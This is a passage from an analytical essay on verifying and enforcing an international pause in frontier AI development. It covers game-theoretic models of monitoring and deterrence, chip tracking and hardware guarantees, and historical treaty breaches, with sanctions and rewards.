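which is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. With u = 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the lead, or 12 months for a lead of six. Gan takes both of these figures from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgments, and works backwards to the role of diffusion. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured the real share.

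If both states have agreed to pause and the follower secretly carries on, the leader has these 12 months, less the time it needs to restart, to detect the breach. The leader can lengthen this period in advance. In the full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as controls on chip exports might, raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, as better protection against theft might, raises it to 14.9 months.

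### What deterrence costs

Gan then builds a game around the window. Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side races alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 (both pause)

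T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 (racing alone)

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 (both race)

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 (pausing alone)

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose all the inputs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Both states pay in advance for monitoring, which turns up an existing breach at an average rate of m findings a month. A breach stays hidden through a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors find it in time, the other state restarts and the cheater ends up with R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. It does at least as well by keeping the pause if

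C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w

With Gan's payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month. At this rate, inspectors take 31 months on average to find a breach and catch only 32 per cent of breaches within the window. That is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not, compared with keeping the pause.

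There is also a limit to what each state will pay. A unit of monitoring costs each of them 27, and neither will join unless the pause, after this expense, is worth at least as much as a race. The most they will pay for is therefore

m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 0.056

The two limits are equal when 0.383/w is 0.056, at a window w of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring that would deter a breach costs more than either state gains from the pause.

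Deterrence in this sense offers little protection against a government that cheats anyway. To have a 50% chance of catching a breach within 12 months, the states would need 0.058 findings a month, slightly above the rate they are willing to pay for. The example therefore depends on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. A state that feared a reckless rival would want much better monitoring than the formula requires.

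### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During a pause, neither side's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both sides keep installing chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more research capacity to close the same gap.

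| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from the pause after paying for it | Is the pause worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is worth no more to each state than a race. In month 24 the states could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breach, but the pause would then be worth only 0.70 to each of them, compared with 1.0 for a race.

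Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, but the month 18.9 figure comes from one set of invented payoffs and is not a forecast for Plan A or any other treaty. The shrinking of the window is better supported, because it follows from growing compute whatever the payoffs are. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 10.9. If the follower's compute stopped growing when the pause began, its catch-up time would stay constant at somewhat more than 12 months. A treaty that also limited chip production would therefore slow or stop the shrinking of the window.

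Two of Gan's assumptions make the window shorter than it might be. The secret programme uses all of the follower's research capacity, whereas a real one would have only the chips it could hide. Gan also counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes the level at which both had paused. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits until a 36-month pause ends, the follower overtakes the leader. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A secret breach is therefore decisive in this example only if a temporary lead is very valuable in itself.

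### Cheaper monitoring, slower answers and closer rivals

Monitoring costs and the time a state needs to restart make a large difference to how long the agreement pays:

| Cost of a unit of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| 27 | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| 54 | Never | Never | Never |

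Halving the cost reduces the window the states need from 6.89 months to 3.45. (The 31.8 in the top row is close to the end of the 36-month pause, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.) At the baseline cost, each month a government spends confirming a report, arguing about it and restarting its programme shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

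Rivals that are more alike have less time to find and answer a breach. A follower that advances mainly through its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and two equal states have no gap to close. For equal states, Gan assumes a breach becomes decisive once the cheater has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months at the start of the race.

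| The two rivals | Window at the start (months) | The agreement pays until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months apart, diffusion supplies 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, 6 months' progress is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Level, 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
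| Level, 18 months' progress is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an agreement between near-equals seemed to depend mostly on verification. In Gan's model, near-equals also have the least time to verify. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. But at half the baseline cost, an agreement with such a follower could at least begin, because 4.4 months is more than the 3.45 required.

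Unequal stakes also shorten the agreement. If the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from pausing and has more reason to cheat. The agreement then stops being worth keeping in month 10.8, or in month 2.9 if the leader expects to win 60 per cent.

States can make the agreement last longer by doing safety research during it. Gan considers a term that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that both comply. His simulations suggest this would cut the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third. If the same cut lowers the 10 per cent risk in the game to 6.8 per cent, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The states then gain more from the pause and less from cheating, so they can manage with a window of 5.44 months, and the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5. This works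 as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

### When a race is too dangerous to restart

Monitoring deters a cheater only because the other state would respond by racing. After a breach, that state must choose between R and S. With Gan's payoffs, restarting would win back strategic control worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and add 0.8 in spending and danger, so the threat is credible.

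If a race is dangerous enough, the leader's threat to restart development may not be credible. In the simulations behind the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both states race from the start. At that level, restarting recovers only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 that development adds in cost alone. A leader that discovered a breach would therefore prefer to keep waiting. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. The same problem arose in Chicken, where a joint race was too terrible to serve as a punishment.

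Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and in this version the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is worthwhile from then until month 10.4. For the first half-year, it has to rest on something other than deterrence, such as trust or the fact that neither side has yet prepared a secret programme. If full-speed development by one state carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause brings so little benefit that it stops being worthwhile in month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps it worthwhile until month 5.3.

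Every finding in Gan's game is also true and public, but false alarms would make agreement harder. The game covers one round of decisions at a time, and the prospect of repeated renewals could make agreement easier.

### Waiting for the other side to stop first

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about danger in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop for good and nobody can threaten to restart. Racing for ever ceases to be an equilibrium once the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped falls below

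(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard rate, r the discount rate, and α and β the rates at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. If the hazard in their main example doubles, this limit rises from 15 time units to 35, so the more dangerous the technology is, the slower the news can be. A deadly race ruins the threat on which Gan's agreement depends, but here it simply gives each firm a stronger reason to stop.

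That result assumes the danger ends when development stops. If systems already built stay dangerous, a risk that is high from the start can prolong the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

Even when each firm learns what the other is doing quickly enough to rule out an endless race, the firms don't stop immediately. The first to stop makes no progress while the other keeps building until it learns of the stop, so each would rather stop second. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which holding out harms both sides and the first to give in loses the prize. Here the prize is the extra progress the second firm makes before it finds out that the first has stopped.

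Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show why faster news shortens this standoff. Payoffs are measured in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time. In the main example, stopping second is worth 0.63 more than stopping first if news takes 0.1 time units on average, and 0.34 more if it takes 0.05. In both cases, each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while both keep racing, so holding out soon costs a firm more than it would gain by stopping second. Once monitoring is fast enough, the amount by which firms overshoot the limit that instant news would impose shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. But fast news helps only if the technology is dangerous enough. When the hazard is low relative to the profits from further progress, a firm keeps building whatever its rival does. Similarly, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two economists' separate model of pacing, no lag was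 short enough to help when the hazard was below a certain level.

### What inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divides the inspectors' task into three parts: watching the chips that states have declared, following new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

Declared data centres are the easiest to guard. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate joint control of everything that enters or leaves them as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors could also check each chip's identification number and activity log, as well as the records of large training runs, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Wasil and colleagues point to the tamper-evident seals that nuclear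 inspectors already use.

It is harder to establish what the chips are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in the data centres, and another centre that both sides had checked and that could run tests without revealing secrets. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also thinks that verification research must progress significantly before states could check compliance with confidence.

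A complete shutdown would be simpler to verify, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the power is off. But many chips would keep running under MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models, and under pacing, which lets development continue. Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which is enough time to build what Harack and colleagues describe. Governments that agreed to a pause in an emergency would have to start with seals, cameras and power meters.

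New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, a cheater has only the chips it hid before the agreement began.

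Those chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. It could identify the buildings housing the chips for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have unknown owners. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 processors, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would require states to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, so for clusters of between 16 and 10,000, inspectors would rely mostly on power records, informants and spies.

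A site at the upper end of that range would have 10,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, the site would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly three days. A run a hundred times larger would take between nine and ten months. Inspectors who find breaches at Gan's starting rate would have a 26 per cent chance of discovering the site before the larger run ended, and almost no chance of catching the smaller one. Such inspectors could deter a long, large programme under Gan's assumptions, but they couldn't enforce a low threshold. The threshold would also have to keep falling if better methods let developers do more with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of the task that fails first.

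The burden of monitoring is also uncertain. Gan counts only the resources it takes and leaves out the loss of security from inspections, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. If that loss were as large as the resource burden, the total would double and Gan's agreement would never start. Much therefore depends on whether Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is right that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

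### Controls that are easy to abandon

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a tamper-proof security processor that would sit beside each AI chip. States could have the processor report how the chip has been used and leave any response to governments, or have it block forbidden computations under rules that a state could change only with the consent of others.

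Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable than one that blocks violations through rules built into chips, although blocking sounds safer. If one state breaks a reporting agreement, the other learns of it quickly and can use its own chips without restriction the same day. If one state secretly gets around built-in rules, the other may discover the breach but be unable to respond because the rules still restrict its own chips. The cheater keeps its head start until the other removes the rules. In Gan's terms, built-in rules lengthen the restart, and each extra month puts the complying state at a serious disadvantage.

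They support the argument with a small model. Let a joint pause be worth 1 to each state, winning a race be worth V, and both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if it doesn't, the pause holds when

V × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.74 for p. Quick detection keeps p near one half, and a long head start pushes it towards 1. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to V. At V = 2 the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. At V = 3 it is 0.37, and a state with an even chance of winning would prefer an open race to the pause.

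Their argument has exceptions. If a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, no response would come in time, and rules that block the computation would be safer. They doubt this is plausible at present. A reporting agreement could also collapse suddenly, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready to use, although fear of such a collapse might help keep both sides in it.

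Either version works only if the processors have not been tampered with, so inspectors would have to test samples of the finished devices. If they examine one in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device in a batch that contains 1,000 of them, and a 95 per cent chance if it contains 3,000. Neither version covers chips without the processor, including any that a state hid before the agreement.

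### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had no treaty or inspectors, but each could expect to notice a large explosion in the atmosphere within days. The pause lasted nearly three years. It continued even after President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, and after France, which had made no commitment to stop, carried out its first test in February 1960.

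The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium openly, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more within about two months, including the largest in history. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it wasn't ready to begin a series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the breach.

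The Soviet return to nuclear testing was detected immediately, so all of the delay was in the American response. Soviet scientists had prepared their test series in secret while American preparations lagged. President Kennedy cited these secret preparations in March 1962 when he explained why he would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". In Gan's example, a state that needs eight months to restart would require a catch-up time of 14.9 months, but only 12 months are available, so the agreement could never begin. A government that pauses AI development therefore has to keep its teams and data centres ready to resume, which makes its pause look less sincere to the other side.

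The Soviet head start was not decisive, since both sides already had large arsenals, and that may be why the episode did so little lasting damage. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Low thresholds were hard to police then too. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with nuclear yields too small for anyone abroad to notice, which Washington did not count as tests.

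### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise.

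Evidence that the Soviet Union was breaching the Biological Weapons Convention appeared in April 1979, four years after the treaty took effect, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Strong confirmation of the wider weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992.

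More than 14 years therefore passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. Inspectors working at the modest rate that Gan's example initially requires would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the programme for that long. But Gan assumes that findings are true and public, which leaves out disputes over evidence like the one about Sverdlovsk. A government had evidence of a breach there, the accused state had an explanation, and the dispute lasted longer than any AI response window would allow.

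The convention also shows that an easy exit makes an agreement more stable, as Aarne and Petrie argue, only if a secret breach is likely to be discovered. A member can leave with only three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in because it could break the rules secretly and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

Even if the United States had discovered the Soviet biological weapons programme earlier, it might not have restarted its own. It had given up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them when it had nuclear ones, and it did not revive them when it learned of the Soviet programme. A state that has paused frontier AI development would probably find it harder to stay out of a renewed race, unless it thought the race too dangerous to join. Its rival would also find it harder to hide a frontier AI programme than a biological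 weapons laboratory, as long as such a programme needs tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them.

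## Whether punishment deters and who pays for it

The Soviet Union suffered little for breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, even after other governments learned of the breach. Catching one cheater deters the next only if a penalty follows. Some state has to impose that penalty, and doing so usually hurts that state too.

### How large a penalty must be

Let G be what a state gains from a breach, p the chance that inspectors catch it, and F the penalty. A state that cares only about its own payoff keeps to the pause if

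p × F > G

In the four-player example, a state that raced while the others paused got 44 instead of 32, a gain of 12. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 12/0.3 = 40 if inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and 120 if they have a 10 per cent chance. Even the smaller penalty is more than a state gets from a whole period of pausing.

These figures assume that the cheater keeps its gain. If inspectors can make it give the gain back, any further penalty above 28 is enough. Delay raises the penalty needed. For a state with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives six periods late must exceed 75. A larger prize raises it too. If racing alone is worth 140 instead of 44, even an immediate penalty must exceed 360. It may be impossible to punish a state that has built a decisive system before the penalty arrives.

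It might seem that a harsh enough penalty could make up for poor inspections, but inspectors also accuse innocent states. Let a be the chance that they wrongly accuse a state that has kept the pause. Honest states then pay the penalty sometimes too, so the condition becomes F > G/(p − a). An honest state expects to lose a × F by joining. If the alternative is a joint race, the pause is worth 12 more to it (32 instead of 20), so it joins only if a × F is below 12. With p at 30 per cent:

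| Chance of a false accusation | Penalty needed to deter a breach | Highest penalty honest states would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | No limit |
| 6% | 50 | 200 |
| 15% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 120 | 60 |

In this example, no penalty works once inspectors accuse an honest state more than half as often as they catch a cheating one.

### Whether a state would carry out its threat

Under the grim trigger, a state punishes a breach by racing again, which also endangers the state itself. In the version of Chicken from the first section, one racer lowers each state's payoff by 3 and two racers lower it by 9. A state that discovers a breach gets 11 if it races and 13 if it goes on pausing, so it goes on pausing. The other state can predict this. It gets 33 from cheating and 32 from pausing, so it cheats even if its rival is certain to notice.

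Gan gives a general condition for a believable threat. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one state races and p₂ the chance if both do. Restarting is worthwhile if

(1 − p₂) × (strategic control won back) > (extra cost of development) + (p₂ − p₁) × (value of survival)

If Gan's other illustrative payoffs stay the same, this holds as long as p₂ is below about 53 per cent, which is well below the 80 per cent at which the threat failed in the previous section.

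A government could try to bind itself to retaliate, perhaps with a law that automatically restarts development after a confirmed breach. Its rival would have to take the law seriously, but a false alarm could start the race both sides fear. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear threats, described a less drastic method, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state takes steps that raise the risk of disaster for both sides without making it certain, and continues until one side backs down. Resuming AI development in stages would be such a threat. It is more credible than a threat to race forever, but it works only by making the world temporarily more dangerous.

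The other option is to punish the breach without racing. In the Chicken example, a breach that goes on indefinitely lowers the other state's payoff from 32 to 13 in every period, a loss of 19. Suppose that sanctions have a one-in-five chance of restoring the pause from the next period on. That chance is worth about 34 to a state with a discount factor of 0.9. The chance of changing the cheater's behaviour therefore gives the state a reason to impose sanctions, provided that their burden on it is less than 34.

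### When danger helps an agreement and when it hurts

Gan's game and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model seem to give opposite results about the effect of danger. In Gan's game, the agreement has no credible threat behind it when the race is very dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier for firms. The results differ because the models differ in who is exposed to the danger.

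In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one state races, and that figure can stay fixed while the danger of a joint race varies. The following results come from Gan's formulas with only the joint danger changed:

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Value of a joint race | Response window the agreement needs | Would a state restart after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 10.3 months | Yes |
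| 40% | 1.0 | 6.9 months | Yes |
| 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 months | Yes |
| 60% | 0.4 | None is long enough | No |

Danger helps sustain the pause in this game too, up to a point. A worse race makes the pause more valuable by comparison, so states will fund more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. But this depends on the threat to restart, which collapses between 50 and 60 per cent. Once nobody is willing to respond to a breach, a state does better by cheating, because racing alone gives it 3.2 in every row, compared with 2.5 from the pause.

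In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks away alone immediately exposes itself to the hazard. If the hazard is high enough, it deters the firm without inspectors having to find the breach or rivals having to punish it.

The same thing happens in Gan's game if racing alone becomes more dangerous. Once the risk from a single racer passes 34 per cent, a breach is worth less than the pause even if nobody discovers it. To judge whether a rival will cheat, a government therefore needs to know how dangerous the rival thinks racing alone is. The rival's view of a joint race is much less useful, because a government can consistently believe that a joint race would be a disaster and that its own secret project would be safe.

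### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishment can also fail because each victim of a breach would rather leave it to the others. Suppose one of the four states in the example breaches the agreement for a period, and each of the others gets 24 instead of 32. Sanctions that reduced the other states' combined payoff by 12 would bring the cheater back into compliance for the next period. Together the three states would gain 24 from its return, so the sanctions are worth imposing. But each state would gain only 8, less than the 12 it would lose by imposing them alone, and each does best if the other two impose them. This problem, called second-order free-riding, turns punishment into another public goods game.

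In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people leave punishment to others. They had 112 students play in groups of four, with payoffs in tokens that matched the four-player example.

The students played ten periods of the ordinary game and ten in which they could see what each member had contributed and then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and the maximum of ten cost 30. A player who cared only about money would never pay to punish in the last period. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, as it does in a pause with a known end, so among such players the option to punish should have made no difference.

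It made a large difference. Average contributions, out of 20, were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all ten periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each period, all ten periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each period, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of students contributed everything in the last period with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the last period without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and fell as soon as it was removed. Students punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the average of the other members. In the fixed groups, a student who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points and so lost about two-thirds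 of the period's earnings.

Fehr and Gächter published a follow-up in 2002 in which no two of 240 students played together twice, so nobody could benefit later from punishing a free-rider. More than four in five still punished someone at least once. Fehr and Gächter attribute this largely to anger at free-riders.

Governments sometimes act in anger too, but they have to answer for what a sanction costs, so they should not be expected to punish as the students did. Punishment also cost very little in the laboratory. If three students contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the three could each assign one point, at a total cost of 3 tokens, and the free-rider would lose 13.2, more than the 12 gained by not contributing. Few sanctions between large economies hurt the target four times as much as the states that impose them. The difference between the fixed and changing groups is probably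 more useful for a treaty. Both could punish, but students who stayed together settled on full contribution as the standard, while those who kept changing groups never agreed on one.

Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, studied how punishers could survive when others copy the most successful strategy. In the basic model, punishers survive only if punishing harms them much less than it harms their targets. If they can also advertise their punishments, at some further loss to themselves, some defectors learn to recognise them and cooperate out of fear, so the punishers need to punish less often. This helps cooperation even when the loss from advertising is large. A state might build a reputation for punishing by enforcing other agreements, but it would have little chance to build one within a pause, because there might be only one serious breach.

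### When cheaters punish back

People can also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported in *Science* in 2008 on public goods games with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In some cities, such as Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In others, such as Athens and Muscat, they also punished many who had contributed more, often apparently in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens. This antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

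That pattern alone doesn't show which causes which. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, a 2024 paper, notes that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation rather than result from it. In the paper's experiment, which varied how many people cooperated, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

A result from southern Europe is more encouraging for a pause. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared the usual game with one in which the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the usual game, but in the lowest-contribution game punishment raised contributions substantially, players used less of it, and the group ended up better off. A pause that one racing state can ruin is much more like the lowest-contribution game.

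A state considering sanctions against a great power has to account for the expected retaliation. In October 2025 China responded to tighter American export rules by extending its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

### Rewards and sanctions in a model of an AI race

A group could also reward restraint. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishment in a model of competing developers. Two teams race for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions, paying 1 and moving one step, or skips them and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams also share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. If a team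 that skipped precautions wins or ties, it loses everything with probability p. In a population of 100 teams, those that do badly tend to copy those that do well.

When the prize is large, teams as a group do better with precautions if p is above 1 − 1/s. But precautions catch on without help only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a reckless team always beats a careful one to the prize. For s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent:

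| Risk of disaster from skipping precautions | Better for the group | What teams end up doing | Effect of sanctions | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping them | Skipping them | Can impose too much caution | None |
| 33% to 78% | Taking them | Skipping them | Usually the stronger remedy | Help if cheap for their effect |
| Above 78% | Taking them | Taking them | None needed | None needed |

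In this model, a sanction slows both the reckless team and the team that imposes it, and it can work even when it slows both equally. If it stops both completely, teams that impose sanctions beat reckless ones throughout the middle range. Cimpeanu and Han, by contrast, found that ordinary punishment must do little harm to the punisher. The results differ because a reckless team gains nothing unless it reaches the prize.

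When the risk is below 33 per cent, sanctions do harm if they are strong and put little burden on the punisher. Teams that punish gain such an advantage over reckless teams that they become dominant, although the group would have been better off moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Critics such as Castro, who think the danger from superintelligence is speculative, in effect place frontier AI in this range.

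A reward speeds up a careful partner but slows the team that gives it. Suppose the reward adds 3 to the partner's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. By Han and colleagues' formula, teams that reward then have an advantage over reckless ones at any risk above 44 per cent, instead of 78. However, second-order free-riding affects rewards as much as punishment. A careful team that accepts rewards but never gives them does better than one that gives them, so few teams go on giving them.

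Han and colleagues think rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, because rewards don't cause over-regulation. They favour sanctions once the risk is clearly high. Two other findings are less encouraging for supporters of a pause. Adding teams that copy their rival's last move, much like tit-for-tat, doesn't make development safer. Confiscating a reckless team's earnings for any round in which it is caught also changes little, presumably because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize.

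In this model, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. If it also harmed bystanders, the range in which recklessness is best for everyone would shrink, and the case for sanctions would be stronger. The model also represents companies that imitate success rather than governments that plan ahead.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models an institution with a limited budget for supporting agreements between firms choosing technologies. For the same money, rewarding firms that kept their commitments produced more coordination than punishing those that broke them, especially when the budget was small. Sharing benefits, which could make second place acceptable to a laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, might therefore also encourage compliance. A leader that pays out the benefits each year can stop after a breach, so the same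 money serves as a reward and a penalty.

### Trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to penalise outsiders through trade. Members agreed to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

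These penalties were credible because members lost little by imposing them. A country that had restricted its own producers had a strong reason to keep out cheap imports from countries that hadn't. The treaty also rewarded developing countries for joining by giving them ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund that helped pay their costs. It is hard to say how much the trade measures contributed, since chemical companies were also developing substitutes and rich countries expected large health benefits.

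The protocol's later history shows that penalties work only if violations are detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after these reports, without trade sanctions. A detection delay of about six years is acceptable for the ozone layer but would be far too long for a pause in AI development.

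William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate change in 2015. In his "climate club", members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no large group was stable without a penalty. With tariffs of a few per cent, a large club could be stable, though it became harder to sustain as the carbon price rose. A modest tariff can bring in money and improve the terms on which members trade, so a member may gain by imposing it. Nordhaus's design therefore avoids much of the second-order free-riding that weakens other sanctions.

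Tariffs of that size are probably too weak to stop a great power from racing. If a country's exports to the club equal 15 per cent of its national income, a 5 per cent tariff on them amounts to at most about 0.75 per cent of national income a year. That may outweigh the cost of a moderate carbon price, but it is unlikely to outweigh the prospect of military dominance. The tariff might well deter a smaller state that has no hope of winning the race and depends on trade with the club's members.

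An import ban like the Montreal Protocol's has another weakness here, because a country that builds a decisive AI system can profit from it without exporting anything, whereas makers of banned refrigerants usually want to sell them abroad. A pause coalition would do better to withhold what the cheater needs, above all chips.

### Limits on chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Such limits work partly by making a breach less likely to succeed. In Gan's simulations, a leader can pause for 12.0 months without losing its lead, or 13.4 months if the follower's research capacity grows half as fast. If the leader uses the extra time, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 per cent. Gan leaves out what the controls would cost and whether governments could enforce them.

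The threat of an export limit deters a state from breaching an agreement only if the state receives chips while it complies. A country that is already cut off has no chip supply to lose, so a coalition that wanted to make this threat would first have to sell it chips. But the state that cheats keeps any chips delivered before the breach and can use them to race. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by keeping large clusters in supervised facilities, although a government could still seize the ones on its own territory.

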